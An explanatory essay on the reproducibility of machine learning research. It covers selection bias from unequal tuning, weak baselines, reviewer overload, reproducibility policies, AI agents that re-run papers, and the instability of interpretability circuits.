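Most of these errors can happen without fraud. Suppose a doctoral student invents a new way of training image classifiers, and the standard method has a published accuracy of 90%. Her first attempt gets 87%, so she looks for bugs, lowers the learning rate, tries another network and checks the score after each change. A few weeks later she reaches 91% and stops. She has no comparable reason to work on the standard method, so she copies the published 90% into her table.

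Suppose a student reports 91% for her new method, because that was its best run, and 90% for the old one. Reviewers see that the new method beats the old one and recommend acceptance. The paper also has to say why the method works, so she writes an explanation that fits the result she already has. The following year, another student copies both numbers. If the 90% came from a poorly tuned run, it can stay in the tables for years, as the contrastive loss's low score did in metric learning.

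She searched for faults only until she started winning. Psychologists know this pattern well. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues describe in *The worst of both worlds* how analysts who choose how to process their data after seeing the results can steer towards the conclusion they want without realising they are doing anything improper.

### Fifty attempts against five

We can calculate how large a gain this produces. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of different configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. If $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$, the best of $n$ independent attempts lies on average

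$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

points above the mean. For 50 attempts this is about 2.25 points, and for 5 it is about 1.16. A team that tries 50 configurations of its own method and 5 of the baseline will therefore report an average gain of 1.1 points from nothing. The best of all 55 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the team's method wins 50 times out of 55, or 91% of the time.

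Researchers had to beat the best published score to get into a leading conference, and often didn't report how many models they had trained before the winning one. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) argued that experimental rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results. Economists use the phrase for auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that if models are equally good and their scores accumulate step by step, the leader's expected advantage comes entirely from selection.

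Giving both methods 50 attempts removes the gap on average, but each reported score is still 2.25 points too high. If the spread comes only from luck in the seed and the test photographs, the team can remove this excess by retraining each chosen configuration with a new seed and scoring it on new photographs.

Usually, though, some configurations really are better than others. If half of the variance came from real differences and half from luck, the chosen configurations would keep half of their lead over the mean on fresh data, or 1.12 points after 50 attempts and 0.58 after 5. The new method would still appear about half a point better because its developers had found better settings for it. Fresh test data can't correct that, so a fair comparison also needs an equal tuning budget.

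When budgets were unequal, readers can still make a fair comparison if the team publishes all its scores. With $B$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(B)}$, the expected best of $n$ attempts is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} x_{(i)} \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n \right].$$

For scores of 88, 89 and 91, the expected best of two attempts is $(88 + 3 \times 89 + 5 \times 91)/9 = 90$. A reader could use the same formula to estimate what the new method would have scored with only 5 attempts.

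Researchers can disagree about what counts as an equal tuning budget for two methods. Fifty attempts may cover the useful settings of a method with one hyperparameter but only a small fraction of those for a method with eight, and a single attempt may take a minute for one method and a day for the other. Researchers can at least report the budget so that readers can judge whether the comparison is fair.

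### Explanations and equations

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe four bad habits, with examples from well-known researchers and from their own papers. One is presenting speculation as explanation. Batch normalisation, a technique from 2015, helps networks train by rescaling their internal activity. Its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, wrote that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", but they didn't say how to measure this shift. Another paper from the same year already treated the idea as well known, and later experiments suggested that the explanation was wrong.

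Researchers also fail to identify where a gain came from. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom re-tuned several language models and found that a series of improvements credited to new network designs had come from better hyperparameters. With equal tuning, the best model was the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997. A team that makes five changes at once can run an ablation study, removing the changes one at a time to see which ones matter. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that many papers leave this out and so imply that every change was necessary.

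Lipton and Steinhardt call a third habit "mathiness", a term the economist Paul Romer used for mathematics that sounds precise but is only loosely connected to the claims around it. The paper that introduced Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, included a theorem about convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and the proof was later found to be wrong. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper because reviewers take them as a sign of technical depth.

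The remaining habit is careless language. In 2017, a team reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Their classifier had low error on images from the same source as its training data, but dermatologists see patients in widely varying circumstances.

Only one of these habits, failing to trace a gain to its source, directly creates an illusory improvement. The others make readers more confident than the experiment justifies. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that all four were becoming more common, but they chose examples to illustrate the problem and did not count how often it occurs.

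### What psychology doesn't share

Hullman and colleagues compare machine learning's errors with those that led to psychology's replication crisis. Psychologists tended to use small samples and noisy measurements, and looked for analyses that gave a statistically significant effect. Machine learning researchers look for a score that beats the best published one. In both fields, people choose how to process data after seeing results, leave out failed attempts and state their conclusions too broadly.

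Untuned baselines are more specific to machine learning, because a control group in psychology has no learning rate to tune. Hullman and colleagues also list the sensitivity of results to hyperparameters and computing budgets, and the reporting of a method's best score instead of its average. Leakage has a parallel in psychology, where researchers sometimes use the same data to choose a model and to judge how well it fits. A more unusual problem is that many researchers don't have the computing power to attempt to replicate results from the largest models.

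They also argue that many claims in machine learning are impossible to refute. If a paper reports 91% accuracy on a dataset, new photographs can't prove it wrong, because nobody has defined what population of photographs the dataset represents. They add that in the rare cases where researchers have collected new samples, the original claims did not hold. That is too pessimistic about image classification, where most papers claim that their model outranks earlier ones, and the ranking held up on Recht and colleagues' new photographs.

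Hullman and colleagues think problems may be easier to repair in machine learning than in psychology, because machine learning researchers earn respect by redefining a problem to overcome a weakness. After they discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, for example, they developed training methods to make classifiers more robust. Psychologists have fewer opportunities to turn a failure into a new method. But this incentive may not help with badly tuned baselines, the most common error in the earlier cases, because a researcher who exposes one has no new method to offer.

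### Computing costs and overworked reviewers

Re-tuning a baseline requires new training runs, while copying its reported score requires none. A team that re-tunes ten older methods, with 50 attempts each, needs 500 more training runs. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that researchers can often meet their standards with a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. That is realistic for a linear recommender that trains in 12 seconds, but not for the full set of Atari games, where five runs take more than 1,000 days of computing.

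Reviewers could insist on better comparisons, but they have little reason to. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that conferences usually review a paper in a single round. If a reviewer rejects a flawed paper with strong results, its authors can submit it elsewhere unchanged, and the next reviewers may miss the flaw. Accepting the paper can therefore seem like the best option.

Conference submissions have also grown very quickly. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions to ICML doubled in one year, from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 in 2026 (ICML). ICLR had 19,809 submissions for 2026 (Paper Copilot, *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*). For 2027 it had about 60,000, according to Hiemstra (2026), who shared another researcher's post saying that this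 was more than in all previous years combined.

Conferences have recruited many more reviewers to keep up with submissions, but experienced reviewers are still scarce. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people for 2026, while submissions doubled to nearly 29,000. NeurIPS had to appoint more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, and its programme chairs acknowledged that growth makes decisions noisier. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, likewise say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

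Some reviewers now use language models to help with their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited use. The policy had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey said they had used a model anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the policy than about the effect of the models.

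Reviewer overload can't be the original cause of weak baselines. Search researchers were already publishing gains that didn't accumulate between 1998 and 2008, long before submissions grew so numerous. Even a reviewer with a full week can't tell that a team tried 50 configurations of one method and 5 of the other unless the paper reports it or the reviewer re-runs the experiments.

### The case for speed

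The statistician David Donoho takes a much more favourable view of the same culture. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he credits machine learning's rapid progress to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, the combination of shared data, code that anyone can re-run, and public challenges in which researchers compete for the best score on the same task. A researcher can hear about a result, run the experiment within minutes, change something and post a better score, which other people then try to beat.

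Donoho argues that a field needs shared data, shared code and challenges with a common score. Entrants to the Netflix Prize had shared data and a common score but didn't have to share their code, so others couldn't build directly on their work. Much clinical research lacks shared data because patient data are private. Scientists who share data and code without a challenge have no common score to improve, so fewer people have a reason to re-run each other's work. Donoho had not expected challenges to matter so much, and came to this view reluctantly.

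On this account, false claims do limited damage because other researchers can quickly test them. In psychology, by contrast, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published analyses in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows gave the original results. Journals are slow to correct such problems. Lipton and Steinhardt note that publishing a single economics paper can take years. Journals are also overloaded. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent case in which a journal rejected a manuscript without review because the journal had too few reviewers.

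Several readers of drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's article compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. This method estimates each adjustment from a small sample of the data, and many rough steps tend to reach a good solution faster than fewer exact ones. The 2012 AlexNet paper proposed several techniques without ablation studies, and some of them later proved unnecessary. Running those compute-intensive experiments first would have delayed a result that changed the field.

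Suppose a cautious field publishes 20 findings a year and 16 are true, while a fast one publishes 100 and 30 are true. The fast field produces almost twice as many true findings, along with 70 false ones. If researchers can check a finding in a day, sorting all 100 takes 100 days of work, which is worth doing for the extra true findings. If each check takes three months, sorting them takes 25 years of work, and most of the false findings will stay in circulation. Publishing fast is therefore worth the many false claims only when checking is quick, and shared code and data make it quicker.

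### Which errors does this correct?

The defence works well for mistakes that are visible in code or data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the unusual split behind SpectralCF's results because its developers had shared their data, and Shehzad and colleagues found KGIN's leaked test data by running its code. Musgrave and colleagues found undisclosed cropping and frozen layers by reading other teams' code. But Donoho's conditions were often not met, including for most of the neural recommenders in the 2019 study.

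It also works fairly well for test-set feedback. The Kaggle contests and the new ImageNet photographs showed little damage from years of competition on public scores. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend competitions as the best way to evaluate generative AI, seven years after Sculley warned about the winner's curse. The positions are compatible because a well-run competition can score everybody on data they haven't seen.

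Lucky seeds are harder to deal with. Donoho concedes that arbitrary adjustments can win a close contest through random noise, and he relies on the community's review to decide which advances matter. Shared code lets people repeat a run, but someone still has to fund enough runs to tell a real gain from luck. A public ranking with one score per method doesn't show how much that score varies across runs.

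Sharing code and data does least to fix weak baselines. When Shehzad and colleagues ran the code for DCCF and BIGCF, they got almost exactly the published scores, but simple methods still beat both models. Bad scores also spread more easily when results are easy to copy. In an open contest, anybody can tune an old method and win with it, but in ordinary papers researchers choose which methods to compare against and prefer to spend their effort on a new one. Search researchers had shared test collections, a common measure and, from 2005, a strong free baseline in Terrier, but their published gains still did not accumulate from one paper to the next. Donoho could reply that few of those papers came with code that others could re-run, but metric learning researchers did share code, and low baseline scores still circulated in their field for years.

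A challenge also can't show whether researchers chose the right task. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that which method looks best depends on many factors besides merit, including which benchmarks a community adopts. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, add that when a single rule determines which ideas survive, those that don't fit it can't develop, even if they would have been useful later for another purpose. Donoho's own account of AlexNet supports this worry. He believes that other designs, easier to explain and cheaper to run, could have produced the same improvement in 2012, but AlexNet won the contest and attracted the investment.

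Public scores also don't test explanations. Batch normalisation would have ranked just as high with a different theory, or with none, so competition gave nobody a reason to check the theory. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. That standard is harder to meet than a high score, and it is more relevant to interpretability, where the explanation is usually the result.

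## Which corrections stuck?

Joelle Pineau was one of the researchers who showed that ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings could be split into two groups whose results looked like those of different algorithms. Two years later, in 2019, she helped NeurIPS introduce a programme to make its papers easier to check. Other researchers have since pressed for better statistics, fairer baselines and somewhere to publish failed replications.

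A correction has stuck if it passes three tests: most researchers follow it without prompting, somebody checks for it and holds back papers that fall short, and more published findings survive re-testing than before. A practice can pass one test and fail the others, as when every author fills in a form that nobody reads. The third test is the hardest to apply because it requires the same measurement before and after the change, and hardly anyone has taken both.

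### Sharing code and data

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the NeurIPS programme: a policy on code, a checklist that every author had to fill in, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The organisers expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, and authors could wait until the final version to provide it. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging authors to submit code and promising to consider it when choosing papers. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so the NeurIPS policy may not explain the whole increase.

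Sharing code is now the default. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers at random from NeurIPS 2025 and found code for 87 (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Most of the increase probably came by 2019. About 9% of that year's submissions were mainly theoretical, and excluding a similar share of the accepted papers would raise the 2019 figure to as much as 82%.

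Enforcement of code sharing is weak. In 2019, about 40% of authors reported including code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers said they had code in 5,298 cases and looked at it in 2,255. The current NeurIPS guidelines, reprinted in Huang, Zhao and colleagues' *Focal Reward* (2026), rule out rejecting a paper just for not including code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

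*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, reports an attempt to reproduce highly cited empirical AI papers. The team selected 30 of the most cited from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They fully or partly reproduced the results of six of the seven papers for which they had the original code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 for which they had just the data and had to write the code themselves (33%). Code was useful even when it was poorly documented, while poor documentation of the data often led to failure.

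The sample is small. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful. The time limit matters too, because many of the attempts without code ran out of time. Gundersen and colleagues also counted a paper as fully reproduced if every experiment they finished agreed with it, even when they had finished only one out of ten.

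Their study shows that code makes checking easier, but it can't show whether papers have become more reliable since code sharing spread. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme improved quality. The share of neural recommender papers with runnable code hardly changed between 2019 and 2025. Released code is also often incomplete. Iversen and colleagues used an AI program called AuditOwl to look for the code behind each paper's results. In only 8 of the 100 papers did it find code for every result it traced.

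The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a study that used a GPT-5-based program to look for objective errors in published papers, described in the Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026). The average number of errors per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. But more than half of the errors in the study were in mathematics or formulas, which code sharing was unlikely to fix, and papers with longer appendices have more room for mistakes.

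### Can shared code hide errors?

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that conferences should not require authors to submit code. When a paper comes without code, other researchers have to write their own version to use its method, so every successful use is also a replication. Methods that nobody can rebuild should drop out of use, and authors who want citations have to explain their work clearly. When the code is public, people can copy it without noticing that the paper leaves out a step.

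Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Researchers used and studied it for six years, mostly through the original code, before anyone publicly documented that the code uses a different procedure from the one described in the paper. Raff and Farris knew of no successful replication from the paper alone.

But people could discover the mismatch only because they could compare the code with the paper. Doc2Vec, a follow-up method for whole paragraphs, is a better test of Raff and Farris's argument. Gundersen and colleagues found its data but not its code, and got no result. By Raff and Farris's reasoning, researchers should have abandoned it. Yet *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, even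 though one of its two authors has said publicly that the results were not reproducible.

Raff and Farris concede that they have no good evidence that withholding code helps, and are not sure how to design an experiment to test this. They are more convincing when they warn that a reviewer who runs the code and gets the published number may conclude that the paper is sound. The recommenders DCCF and BIGCF would have passed that check even though they performed worse than nearest neighbours.

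### Error bars and repeated runs

The 2019 checklist also had questions about statistics. Authors reported clearly defining their measures in 87% of submissions, but answered that error bars were not applicable in 36%. Since 89% of submissions included a description of how the authors ran their experiments, at least a quarter must have contained experiments for which the authors considered error bars irrelevant.

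The current NeurIPS checklist has one question on the subject, about whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the data split or initial weights, but there is no minimum number of runs. An author can therefore answer "yes" after measuring only a minor source of variation.

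Huang and colleagues' paper, for example, proposes a new way of combining several scores into one reward when training language models, and reports average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points over the strongest older method. They answered "yes" because they had averaged their main results over several evaluations and put error bars on most experiments, but disclosed that the cost had kept them from repeating all the training runs with different seeds. Error bars from repeated tests of one trained model leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger, as it was in the low-resource language study.

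One paper can't show how often this happens. In 2020, Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of checklist answers as an open question, and Iversen and colleagues write that people still rarely verify the answers. The broader record is discouraging. Free tools such as rliable have made confidence intervals easy to calculate since 2021, but teams still have to pay for the runs, and the seed problem returned when researchers began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason.

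### Equal tuning for baselines

Weak baselines did more damage than lucky seeds in several of the earlier cases, but conferences have done less about them. The NeurIPS checklist covers how authors chose their hyperparameters, and the guidelines recommend providing scripts for the baselines as well as the new method. The checklist has no question about whether authors tuned both equally, and no major conference appears to require this.

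Conferences could more easily require authors to report how many configurations they tried for each method than require equal tuning budgets, which are hard to define. A reviewer who saw that a paper tried 50 configurations of the new method and one of the baseline could at least ask whether more tuning would have improved the baseline.

Without a rule requiring it, correction depends on volunteers. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that claimed its new optimiser beat a widely used one, but had tuned the older optimiser badly. The researcher who discovered this reported it only on Twitter, explaining that the research community would not value a paper about it.

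Choosing settings on validation data is the least demanding part of a fair comparison, but it has not become standard in metric learning, as DeMoor and Prevost complained. It uses some training data and very little computation, and anyone with the code can check whether a team did it.

### Somewhere to publish a failed replication

Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) in 2018 as a small experiment at ICLR. Many participants were students reproducing a paper for a course. At NeurIPS in 2019, participants signed up to re-test 173 papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers then raised the challenge's status by moving publication to the journal TMLR in 2023, holding a separate conference in 2025 and making it an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

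The new track does not give these papers the same status as others at NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first get their study accepted by TMLR, and they present it at the conference, but it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, at least four of them about interpretability. Sixteen is fewer than the 84 reports of 2019, though those did not have to pass journal review first, and it is a tiny fraction of the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS each year.

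The RecSys conference appears to have gone further. Said and Bellogín count two papers in its reproducibility track in 2020, three in each of the next two years, seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 22 in 2025. But in 2023 the organisers also began to accept datasets, software, new evaluation methods and surveys. Seven of the eight papers from the track's first three years re-examined a particular earlier paper, compared with only five of the 14 in 2024. Such studies rose from one in 2020 to five in 2024, a much smaller increase than in the track's total. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the scope to replications, reproductions and resources such as datasets, and required re-tests to offer new insights, not just repeat an experiment.

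A successful critique can attract attention. Rendle and co-authors' comparison of the dot product with neural networks, from the track's first year, had 365 citations and over 17,000 downloads by early 2026. But Schaeffer and colleagues report that a critique of a well-known paper in the online journal Distill got only 2% as many citations as the original.

They propose that the main conferences create a permanent track for refutations and critiques. They point out that these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for others to attach a correction. A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that a method of compressing training data also protected privacy. Other researchers replied that it protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, but conferences had no clear place for such a reply. Reviewers would assess critiques like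 any other paper, and the authors being criticized would take part in the review. The track would also cover results that are reproducible but misleading. David Donoho, who in 2023 praised the field's fast correction of errors, is one of the proposal's authors.

NeurIPS published the proposal among its 2025 position papers and has since adopted something close to parts of it. For 2026, it added "negative results" as a type of main-track paper, with a high bar for originality (NeurIPS, 2026). The two examples it gives are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once and a 2016 paper that overturned common beliefs about why neural networks generalise. A paper showing that last year's prize paper used an untuned baseline would probably not be original enough.

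The reproducibility track is a better fit. Three of the proposal's authors won one of its outstanding paper awards for 2026 for a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. But neither change gives readers of a flawed paper a link to its refutation.

### Agents that re-run papers

These venues depend on people willing to spend weeks on somebody else's experiment. By late 2026, AI agents could do much of that work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent called Faraday to replicate papers. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on, as graded by an automated judge whose scores agreed with human assessments. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent made twelve attempts at four papers and matched all 158 of its targets. However, the agent had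 divided the papers into targets itself, differently from one attempt to the next. How closely its numbers matched the originals also varied.

The largest trial took place in summer 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research website AlphaXiv invited the public to re-test every paper accepted at ICML that year. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), participants used coding agents to test a paper's claims one by one and published a log of the work, which an automated judge checked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

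This was cheap. Hugging Face offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants and $4,000 in prizes, or less than $9 for each paper examined, though participants may also have paid for their own agents. But for 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results, so one failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper. Participants also earned places on a public ranking for verified claims, which gave them a reason to start with easy ones.

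A company's audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at the same conference was harsher. 程 reports that 92 of them had at least five claims that agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight. Some failures were due to missing files or outdated software, but others revealed real discrepancies. One paper's selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%.

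Human checks of AuditOwl suggest that such findings are usually right. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies it had reported and judged 1.7% incorrect and a further 8.3% trivial. They did not measure how many faults the program missed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of agents wrote and reviewed their own studies for twelve weeks. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

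Most of this checking concerns whether a paper's claims match its code and data, so it can miss a weak baseline. Agents could help there too by making strong alternatives easier to build. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark built by deleting the central piece of code from 48 published computer science projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had five hours to write each replacement, without internet access, and beat the original in 28 cases. The model may have learned about some of these methods, or better ones, in training. Even so, an agent that can improve on a new method in five hours could probably tune an older one for use as a baseline.

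Conferences have begun to reward automated audits, but no major conference appears to require one for acceptance. NeurIPS invites studies of automated replication to its reproducibility track, which gave its 2026 best paper award to Iversen and colleagues' audit. A company and volunteers carried out the audits of ICML after the conference had chosen its papers.

### Did the cheap corrections last?

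A natural hypothesis is that corrections last when they take little effort and are easy to check, and fail when they require much more work or computing. Code sharing fits, since uploading files takes little time and anyone can see whether a link works. Repeated training runs and re-tuned baselines also fit, because both can multiply a project's computing bill and readers can't easily tell whether the researchers did enough runs or tuning.

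Using validation data in metric learning takes little effort and can be checked, but it did not catch on, which fits the hypothesis poorly. The likely reason is that authors who use it can lose their place in the results table, as DeMoor and Prevost's own scores on CUB200 illustrate. Sharing code, by contrast, helps authors. Raff and Farris note that it brings citations and faster adoption, and Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code. A correction that puts honest authors at a disadvantage needs a rule that binds everyone at once. Kaggle applies such a rule against test-set feedback by hiding the final test data.

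The reproducibility challenge is the opposite exception, since it has lasted eight years even though replication is laborious. Universities supply much of the labour. The University of Amsterdam, for example, built a course around the challenge, so students earn credit for work that would do little for an established researcher's career.

Cost therefore explains part of the record, but it also matters who pays and whether they lose ground to competitors. Agents lower the price of checking a paper, which should help most with discrepancies between papers and code. They don't give an author any new reason to tune a rival's method. As of December 2026, none of the four kinds of correction clearly passes all three tests:

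| Correction | Default practice? | Enforced? | Better outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing code and data | Yes | Weakly | Checking is easier; no clear gain in reliability |
| Error bars and repeated runs | Partly; repeated training is often missing | Mostly by authors' own answers | Seed problems returned in language models |
| Equal tuning of baselines | No | No | Weak baselines persist |
| Replication venues | No; established but small | No duty to re-test papers | Some claims corrected; wider effect unmeasured |

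## Do interpretability findings survive a change of seed, data or method?

In reinforcement learning, changing the random seed can change a score by more than the improvement a paper claims. A paper on a circuit reports a list of connections inside a model, which a program produces from a sample of prompts and chosen settings. If another sample or another reasonable setting gives a different list, readers need to know whether the paper's conclusion changes too.

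### How researchers find a circuit

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good language model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it closely in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, blocks that process each position in the text separately. A connection carries one component's output to a later component. There are 32,491 of them, and a circuit is a small subset that supposedly does the work. Researchers usually find it like this:

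1. Write many pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the altered one lacks the information it depends on, for example because a third name replaces the second "John".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record what each component sends to the others.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but swap in what one connection carried on the altered prompt.
4. Score the connection by how much the swap changes the output, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
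5. Repeat this for every connection and average the scores over all the pairs.
6. Keep the connections whose average passes a threshold.
7. Test the circuit by running the model with clean activity on its connections and altered activity on all the others.

If $Y$ is the output measure, $x$ the clean prompt, $x'$ the altered one and $M_e$ what connection $e$ carries, the score in step 4 is

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big).$$

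Doing this exactly takes two runs per connection and pair, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 pairs, so most researchers use fast approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in a connection's activity and multiplies that slope by the difference between the altered and clean activity. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the slope at several points between the two. Another method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output.

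The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have 150 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is one third. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their connections.

### A hundred resampled datasets

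In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) looked for instability at three stages of this procedure. Their tasks were the one with Mary and John, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions.

In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact score varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Some of this variation is probably real, since a connection may matter more for some prompts than for others. EAP's approximate scores often had a standard deviation larger than their mean, so the approximation added noise of its own.

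Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But step 6 includes only connections above a threshold, so even a 10% error can change which connections near the threshold enter the circuit.

To see how much the final circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, and a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. Here is the average overlap for each model and task, with the rate of wrong answers in brackets:

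| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Later year | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The perfect overlap is less impressive than it looks, because with the standard settings that circuit was a single connection. On verb agreement, the Llama circuits' answers differed from the model's at least three times out of four. Those circuits did not explain the behaviour, so their instability is poor evidence about circuits that do. GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task is a better test, because its circuits matched the model on 89% of prompts. Pairs of them still typically differed in about a fifth of their connections.

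Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts, with average overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80. This is odd, since new prompts should change the result at least as much as resampling old ones. On the Mary and John task, the error rate for Llama-3.2-1B was 15% with new datasets and 66% with resampled ones, a gap far too large to be luck. The original dataset probably differed from the new ones in some systematic way, so the figure of 0.56 may exaggerate how unstable circuits usually are.

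Changing the method had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of the procedure on the later-year task in the instruction-trained Llama. One variant's circuit overlapped by only 0.09 with the most typical circuit, yet the two had error rates of 20% and 19%. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. In their own experiment, only the circuit with one connection met this threshold.

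### Thousands of defensible analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts examining the same model with the same software would give compatible accounts. He registered his plan in advance and tested 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. The settings included the scoring method, the kind of swap and the measure of success, and every option came from a published implementation.

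Just over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned the circuit from each of the other 7,561 into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to the late layers. Requiring every analysis to use the same measure of success reduced disagreement more than any other single rule, but 59% of pairs still gave different statements.

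Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%. Random sets of connections gave 38% under the same conditions, so the procedure does better than random selection. However, the 27% is lowered by circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which always led to the same statement. A breakdown by size, which kept size in the statement, found disagreement in 34 to 58% of pairs for circuits of up to 2,000 connections.

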